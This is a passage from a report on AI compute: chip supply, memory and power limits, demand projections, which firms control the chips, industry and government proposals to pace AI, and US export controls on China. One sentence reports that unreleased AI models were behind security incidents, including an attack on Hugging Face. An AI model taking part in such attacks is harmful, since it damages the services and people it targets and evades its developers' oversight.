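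Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That gain may be hard to repeat, since it came in a single year when Blackwell chips were replacing Hopper ones. Progress within the Blackwell generation has been more uneven. A GB300 rack reads its memory no faster than a GB200 rack, but it holds 20.7 terabytes instead of 13.4, which leaves room for the records of more agents.

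Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run programs and coordinate their steps. AI servers have typically had one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. Quartz (2026), citing an analysis published by SemiWiki, reports that agents shift some of the bottleneck to CPUs, so a data centre could run short of capacity for agents even with spare GPUs.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers join them through advanced packaging, mostly with a method that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

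These shares show that memory and packaging were the bottleneck. By outbidding every other buyer, such as phone makers, the four companies could in principle have had eight times as much advanced logic, but only about a tenth more memory and packaging. To make many more AI chips, suppliers had to expand memory and packaging production.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory have both been expanding quickly. Trade estimates put capacity for CoWoS packaging at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The memory maker Micron valued the market for high-bandwidth memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Packaging capacity and memory sales both nearly doubled, while the computing power of chips sold grew about 2.5-fold, so some of that growth must have come from better chips. The memory figures are in dollars, however, so if prices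 rose, the quantity of memory grew by less.

Faster memory has helped too. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. That series counts chips when they ship, but some may wait a long time for a data centre or never run. It also omits smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose designs put memory on the chip and so avoid the memory bandwidth bottleneck.

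Logic may not stay plentiful. By July 2026, AI chips brought in around a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). This suggests that AI companies now compete with TSMC's other customers on a much larger scale than before, though the revenue share is not comparable with the 12% figure, which counts wafers.

### Power and buildings

More chips also need more electricity. In January 2026, the total capacity of the world's AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents, and the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

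Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold and their power needs doubled every year. If the whole stock of chips followed the same pattern, it would need about 20 gigawatts in January 2027 and 160 gigawatts in January 2030, or 32 times as much as New York City. The largest site would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. These figures are extrapolations, and utilities would have to build very quickly to meet them.

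Operators could still add capacity during a power shortage by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per megawatt. The large efficiency gain from Hopper to Blackwell suggests that a site with a fixed power supply can gain a lot of agent capacity this way. But the operator has to buy the new chips, and retiring old ones early is expensive.

Data centres are a separate constraint. Finished chips ship only about 16 weeks after their logic dies leave the factory, but they can't be used until a data centre has room, power and cooling for them. Slow construction or local opposition can delay a site.

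### Money

The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, duplicating the world's January 2026 stock of AI computing power would cost about $750 billion.

The industry is already spending on that scale. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and argues that speeding up the build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Even keeping up the current pace might require them. Each year, the hardware costs of the leading supercomputers doubled while their performance grew 2.5-fold. If the same held for the industry, another three years of 2.5-fold growth would take annual spending to $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. AI investment already accounted for almost 40% of US economic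 growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed estimate that Epoch AI cites.

AI companies' own spending is rising even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% of its revenue, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Both companies' spending is growing faster than chip sales, which can continue only while they take a growing share of the world's chips or pay more for each one.

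AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for data centres, but they affect capacity only after a delay, because chips already ordered will still arrive and any cuts would be to later orders. If investors stay nervous, capacity growth could slow a year or more after the fall in shares, regardless of demand.

### Efficiency and the cost of a task

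All these growth rates reflect only the gains from running the same models on more and better hardware. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price, and Anthropic priced Claude 3.5 Sonnet at half the price of Claude 2, although both new models were better.

Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart reports a fall of roughly 13-fold a year, which is near the bottom of that range but still faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

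Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of any one model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the improving quality of the models on sale, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Part of the gap with Epoch's figures may arise because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough will see costs fall much faster than the market average.

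Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Some benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data, which would make the models look better than they are. Excluding the suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate.

The price of completing a task has stopped falling. Zhu found that reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Agents also increase token use. Nvidia, which benefits from demand for chips, cites OpenRouter data showing that the average prompt has grown about fourfold and that an agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

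The number of tasks the chips can complete therefore grows more slowly than the number of tokens they can process. If token capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year and the average task needs twice as many tokens as before, the chips can complete only 1.7 times as many tasks. The longer tasks may be worth more, since an agent that uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat reply can sometimes do hours of work.

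Smaller models can still relieve a shortage. Epoch AI expects them to catch up quickly with today's best models, so people who cannot afford the largest models in a shortage need not get worse results than they do now. A user satisfied with today's quality could need less computing every year.

Most users, however, use more tokens when the price falls. Exponential View's finding that a 10% price cut raises token use by 12% to 18% implies that halving the price would raise it 2.1-fold to 3-fold. If the price halved because greater efficiency halved the computing needed per token, the total computing load would still rise by 5% to 50%.

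### When demand overtakes supply

If demand grows faster than capacity, any surplus eventually runs out. With steady growth on both sides, a simple formula gives the time it takes:

**years until demand overtakes supply = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose capacity starts at 36 times demand, demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold. The ratio of capacity to demand then shrinks each year by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9. It falls to about 12 after one year, 4 after two and 1.4 after three, and demand catches up with capacity about four months later.

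The 36-fold surplus is Epoch AI's ceiling for short requests (180 billion tokens per second, including input) divided by estimated world use (5 billion). The 1.5-fold surplus is the ceiling for medium-length requests (6 billion output tokens per second) divided by the most that programmers might want (4 billion). The table also includes a sixfold surplus, roughly what remains of the 36-fold one after correcting for larger models, other chips, research and idle hours. In all three cases, demand grows tenfold a year.

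| Surplus at the start | Capacity grows 2.5-fold | Capacity grows 3.4-fold | Capacity grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-fold | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 6.3 months |

The 4.6-fold column suits agents, so it applies mainly to coding, which has the smallest surplus. Chat depends more on arithmetic, so 2.5-fold or 3.4-fold growth is more realistic for it. Epoch AI's ceilings describe the chips sold by the end of 2025. Counting from then, coding agents would have run out of capacity around the middle of 2026, shortly after the rationing at Anthropic and GitHub. The match is partly luck, because the 4 billion tokens were the top of a hypothetical range. Capacity for short requests to a model of Kimi K2.6's size would last until 2028 or 2029.

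These dates depend far more on how fast demand grows than on the exact height of the ceiling. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, cutting the surplus from 36-fold to 6-fold brings the crossover forward by only 1.7 years. Developers' use of Google's models, for example, was on course to grow about fourfold in a year. If all demand grew at that rate, it would take 22 years to use up a 36-fold surplus with capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, and it would never catch up if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year.

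The crossover is the point at which demand for tokens at current prices exceeds what the chips can produce. After that, AI use would keep growing, but only as fast as capacity, and prices or rationing would determine who got the tokens. At these rates, growth in total use would slow from tenfold a year to 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold, which would still be very fast compared with other industries.

### Shortage or glut

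Agents are the main reason to expect a continuing shortage. They now dominate the traffic on chips that serve customers, according to Quilici and colleagues, and in April 2026 OpenAI began earning more enterprise revenue from agents than from ChatGPT. Suppliers of memory and packaging have little spare capacity, so even a company with unlimited money could not quickly get many more chips unless its competitors got fewer.

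But demand might look stronger than it is. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, warns that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. When chips are scarce, buyers have a reason to order more than they need or to place the same order with several suppliers, and they can cancel the extras once supply improves. Signed contracts such as Anthropic's are better evidence, but they also depend on a company's guess about future sales.

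Tenfold growth may also be too high an estimate of demand from paying customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. At that rate it would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity. If paid use of agents generally grew at that pace, capacity would almost keep up, and a modest surplus could last for years. The revenue Li and Bye project for the end of 2027 would pay for only 4% to 8% of the computing power, which also suggests a glut.

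A shortage still looks more likely than a glut through 2027 for coding agents that use the largest models. Users of these agents were short of capacity in 2026, and their demand has grown at least as fast as supply. The risk of a glut increases after 2027, as companies receive the chips and data centres they ordered during the shortage. A glut would probably begin with older chips, which do less agent work per megawatt, and falling rents would then bring in customers who had found AI too expensive. Companies with long contracts at 2026 prices would have to keep paying those prices while competitors rented the same chips for less.

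## Who holds the AI chips, and whether they could slow AI use

During a shortage, whoever controls the chips decides who gets to use AI. Slowing the world's total AI use is harder because several competing firms each control only part of the stock.

### How much computing each developer had

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to a May 2026 study by Epoch AI. New chips take weeks or months to install, so around 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the usual delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two quarters.

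OpenAI used about 1.7 million AI chips, or 10% to 15% of working capacity. Anthropic had a million or more, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth, but their AI labs got only part of it because both companies also use AI chips to choose the ads and posts people see, and Google devotes about half of its capacity to its cloud business.

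In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for each lab as of December 2025. The last column compares the medians with 16 million working H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
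| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of working capacity. If only 12 million were working, their share was about half. Epoch AI did not break down the remainder, but it probably includes capacity used by smaller developers, by companies that run open-weight models, and for AI in images, biology and robotics.

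The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the figures for their labs as especially uncertain. Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

Figures for later in 2026 are mostly plans and forecasts. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by December. Epoch AI thought that would mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in the same period, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

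### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they are not among the largest owners. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre businesses, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

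Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic, a more typical developer, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

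A company that leases chips decides how to use them from day to day, while the owner decides who gets them when the lease ends and can sometimes end it early. Either could therefore slow AI use. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, as Forlini reported. All three compete with Anthropic, but they have also invested in it and buy its products, so they would lose money by depriving it of chips.

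### Fewer firms higher up the supply chain

Control is more concentrated among the companies that make and design the chips than among those that run AI models on them.

| Layer | Largest firms | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced logic dies | TSMC | about 90% of world production |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
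| Owning AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of computing power |
| Developing leading models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX | about 38% of working computing power |

The TSMC figure comes from Epoch AI's study of chip supplies and covers all advanced chips, including those for phones. The shares measure different things, but that doesn't matter much because the contrast between one dominant manufacturer and a fairly open field of developers is so large.

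TSMC controls only the supply of new chips. If it stopped making AI chips tomorrow, those already in production would still arrive, and then capacity would level off. Existing chips would keep processing requests for years. A manufacturer or designer could therefore slow the growth of AI use but not reduce current use.

Chip designers also depend on the companies they would restrict. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Google and Amazon design their own chips and could order more if Nvidia cut them off, within the limits of memory and packaging supply.

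Google is the only company in three of the four layers. It designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else and develops leading models, so it could do more on its own to slow AI use than any other firm. But others own about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.

### Two labs with a growing share

Developers may gain more control. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025, and their computing power was growing faster than the world's. In its May study, Epoch AI considered what would happen if they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's stock tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

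**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t**

The share would reach 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and just over 80% after five. It would double to 40% after about two and a half years.

The result depends on the difference between two growth rates, and both are uncertain. According to more recent figures, the world's raw computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. If the two labs still quadrupled their own capacity each year, they would double their share in about 1.6 years. If their yearly growth factor were only a tenth higher than the world's, doubling it would take more than seven years.

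Epoch AI presents the projection as a naive illustration. Long contracts already cover much of the world's capacity, and Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their advertising. But even a 40% share, double what the two labs hold today, would let them do more together. If they used half their chips to serve customers, halving that service would withdraw 5% of the world's computing power from public use today, and 10% at the 40% share. The effect on coding agents would be much larger, because the two labs serve so many of them.

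### Whether the firms can measure use

An AI company must count tokens to bill developers and enforce rate limits, so it knows how much each account uses. Companies also measure their own use. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Companies already have the tools to cap use, and the rationing of 2025 and 2026 showed that they can tighten a cap within hours.

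A developer doesn't control every copy of its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Epoch AI estimated in a May study that counting those chips would raise OpenAI's computing power by around 25%. Since OpenAI used about half of its own computing power to serve customers, Microsoft may have supplied a third of all the computing that served OpenAI's models. OpenAI could cap ChatGPT use on its own, but it would need Microsoft's help to cap use through Azure.

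Cloud companies can see some of what their customers do. They can probably tell how busy a customer's chips are, but perhaps not whether the customer is using them to answer requests from the public or to run experiments. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers might learn about its computing needs.

A joint limit would also need a common unit. Tokens would be a poor choice, because a company could stay under a token cap while moving all its users to a larger model that needs several times as much computing per token. A cap on chip-hours would be harder to evade, but companies would have to let someone check their chip use. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees so they can verify its safety practices. Evaluators with such access could probably check chip use as well.

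### Whether they would act together

A company that cuts its customers' AI use risks losing them to a competitor, as happened during Anthropic's shortage. A deliberate slowdown would last only if the main competitors joined it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model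 predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as limits on AI development.

The leading companies can agree on some things, and several of their leaders want to slow down. But these proposals concern how companies build and check models, and don't limit how much people use them. Amodei says pacing does not even mean stopping training.

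Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Agreements among competitors to sell less raise prices, and American law generally treats them as cartels. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the industry's call for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

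AI companies might not profit from a general cut in use, although it is reasonable to suspect that they would. If Exponential View's estimate of how price cuts affect token use also applies to price increases, halving the number of tokens would raise prices by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.9, so revenue would fall by 5% to 22%. Most of the companies' payments for chips would stay the same. The companies might do better by restricting only their best models, which customers would find harder to replace.

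Those payments are a strong reason to keep the chips busy. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a slowdown planned years ahead could leave room to renegotiate, but Anthropic would be paying for idle chips if one started next month.

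SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest evidence of how these firms behave when one could hold another back. SpaceX develops competing models and could have let Anthropic's compute shortage continue, or left the site idle if it wanted less AI use, but it chose the rental income.

This was one company's choice, and SpaceX had the least computing power of the five leading developers. A market leader might have more reason to keep chips from a competitor. SpaceX also has some power over its tenant, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). But if SpaceX ended them, it would have to find another use for the chips or lose the income.

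Companies sometimes slow AI development on their own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down again even at a cost. But Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow development unless the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to competitors if it failed to develop AI that improves itself.

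Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay proposes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The turn to legislation suggests that even the best-known supporter of pacing among the company heads doubts that voluntary agreement will be enough.

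### Where users could go instead

If the leading developers overcame these obstacles and jointly capped use, their customers could switch to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Stewart reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many users would notice it, but few would give up AI because of it.

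The lag would matter even less if companies kept their best new models to themselves. The best model the public could buy would then stop improving, and open-weight developers might match it within months.

Running such a model well takes expensive hardware. The Belgian research centre imec tested open models on 64 coding tasks in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could handle 24 coding sessions at once with GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which leaves too little of that server's memory for users' stored records. It needed eight of the larger B300 chips, at about 20% higher hardware cost, and could handle only 16 sessions.

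Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of the tasks, compared with 62.5% for both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But the tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data, so its real lead is probably smaller. With 16 sessions running, the median task took 38 minutes on Kimi K3 and 26 on GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was roughly eight times slower than Claude Code. A smaller model that fits on one chip solved only about a third of the tasks.

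A company with a few dozen programmers could therefore escape a throttle by renting one or two servers. Escaping on a large scale would take far more chips. If a tenth of the 14 million programmers who use AI every day ran one Kimi K3 session each at the same time, at half a chip per session, they would need 700,000 B300 chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million of the closely related GB300 chips in full racks. The 700,000 figure is probably too high, because large providers could fit more sessions on each chip than imec did, but the users would still need a lot of hardware.

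Private servers also waste capacity. According to data cited by imec, chips serving companies' own developers are busy only 15% to 22% of the time on average, because the programmers all work during the same hours. A provider with customers in many time zones can keep its chips busier. If users moved from shared services to their own servers, the same number of chips would do less work, and AI use would slow somewhat even though nobody had lost access.

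Most people would not need their own server to run open-weight models, because the big cloud companies already offer them alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A throttle that included the five hyperscalers would be much harder to avoid than one that only the model developers applied. But it would still not cover the 29% of the world's computing power held by smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others.

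During a shortage, customers who leave a throttled service have to find spare chips elsewhere. If the leading labs gave up the chips they no longer needed, hosts of open-weight models could rent them and serve the same customers. If the labs kept them, those customers would have to compete for the remaining chips, and prices would rise. Public use would then fall, but the effect on total AI activity would depend on how the labs used the chips they kept.

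### What the labs would do with the freed chips

The labs would have plenty of internal work for the chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development.

Suppose a lab uses 30% of its chips for customers and 70% for research, and then halves what it offers the public. If it moves all the freed chips to research, its research capacity rises by about a fifth, from 70% to 85% of its chips, and just as much of its total capacity is in use as before. OpenAI did the reverse during the image-generation surge, moving chips from research to customers.

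Such a throttle might even speed up AI development. Amodei's main reason for pacing is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a cap on public use alone would free more chips for that work. A slowdown meant to reduce this risk would have to cover companies' use of their own models.

AI companies are already debating whether to limit the use of their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. It reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some people propose keeping future leading models for internal use only, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson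 said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Internal use can still have large effects outside the company. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind several serious security incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Counts of customer tokens would not have included any of this activity.

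Some of Mills's sources suggest that companies could keep their most powerful models in-house and sell access through specific products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would use a narrower service, but the models behind it could be running as much as ever. If companies did this, falling public access would be weak evidence that AI use was falling.

Money limits how far a lab can shift towards internal work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If it had served half as many customers and lost half its revenue, it would have had only $0.2 billion left for other expenses after paying for computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough for about three years of computing at the third-quarter rate, so it could sustain a loss for a while. But its computing bill is growing quickly, and investors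 would eventually object.

A lab that ran short of money would have to give up some of its chips. Their owners could then rent them to another developer, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

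## Limits set by governments: chip export controls, data-centre moratoria and proposed caps

A government can impose the same limit on every company it regulates, so competitors don't have to trust each other to comply. No government has yet capped how much AI people may use. The closest test is the US effort since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which restricted supply while demand for AI there was growing very fast.

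### The export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and widened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to sell there without a licence. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the department started requiring a licence for it too.

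Epoch AI counts those H20 imports as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which understates their value for serving users. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so that figure represents roughly 1.5 million chips. But the H20 reads its memory slightly faster, so each chip could match an H100 when memory speed limits the work, as it often does when a model writes its answer. The 2023 export controls depended mainly on arithmetic speed, so they restricted training much more than inference.

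In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in July 2025, but China restricted imports of it. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences for such chips case by case (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). According to Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026), Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist.

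Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not legally buy, if the data centre was in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap by treating remote access to powerful chips as an export (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule came as Trump was preparing for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)), so the two governments may still bargain over it.

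### Where the chips went

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The United States has about a quarter of China's population, so it has roughly 30 times as much computing power per person. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and the people using them may be in another country.

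The gap also shows at individual sites. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate its computing capacity. They calculated how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove, and from that how much power the servers could use. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they arrived at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

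Huawei's Horinger data centre cost about $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its servers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The cost is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with around $50,000 at Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana. The power is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1 kilowatt at Colossus 1. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power matters less than the shortage of chips.

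Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The gap may widen by 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get within China, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

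### What happened to Chinese AI use

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model became popular worldwide in January 2025, soon ran short of servers. In February it stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts, and did not allow it again for about three weeks. OpenAI, which was not subject to export controls, had a similar problem the following month, so the episode is only weak evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's shortage.

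Official figures show extraordinary growth in the number of tokens China processes each day:

| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 100 billion |
| Early 2025 | just over 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | more than 500 trillion |

The first figure comes from Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), the next three from CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), and the last from TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Hale and others reported 140 trillion in the summer, but this was apparently the March figure, so Chinese use was already much higher when they reported it.

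China's roughly 500 trillion tokens a day equal about 5.8 billion per second, nearly five times Google's total in May and about half of Exponential View's estimate for the whole world. These counts probably aren't fully comparable, but if they are, China handles about half the world's tokens with a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Cheap models may explain part of the difference. A Chinese government research institute put the average price of Chinese models released or sold in 2026 at 13.46 yuan, against 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models (金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026)).

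China's chips could probably handle this load. Its industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, so if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, this capacity is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. If those chips ran Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as the Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's May estimate, they could process about 50 billion tokens per second in short requests, or 18 billion in the longest ones. Reported use would take up 12% of capacity if all requests were short and 32% if all were the longest.

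Those shares assume that every chip serves users at full speed all day. If companies use half their chips for research and the rest average half their top speed, the shares rise to about 50% and 130%. Chips rented abroad add capacity, while the lower efficiency of Huawei chips reduces it. Chinese AI use therefore seems close enough to its ceiling for coding agents to reach it, although much of the traffic could still grow.

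Other evidence also suggests that China is short of computing capacity. In September, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The average price of Chinese models also nearly doubled from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. However, the ministry reported average utilisation of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities, so some had spare capacity.

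The price rise gives a rough idea of how much use the shortage prevented. Exponential View's estimate of how users respond to prices implies that, at the old price, Chinese customers would have used two to three times as many tokens. The controls can't account for all of that difference, because a long price war had just ended, newer models were better, and memory was becoming more expensive everywhere.

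The controls seem to have lowered the level of Chinese AI use without stopping its growth. China's token use rose about a hundredfold in 2025, and its computing capacity grew at least as fast as the world's in the year to June 2026. Without them, China might have had far more capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. By the ministry's count, those chips would have more than doubled China's stock of computing power.

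### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite export controls, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods, tracing chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and estimating how many were sold on China's grey market.

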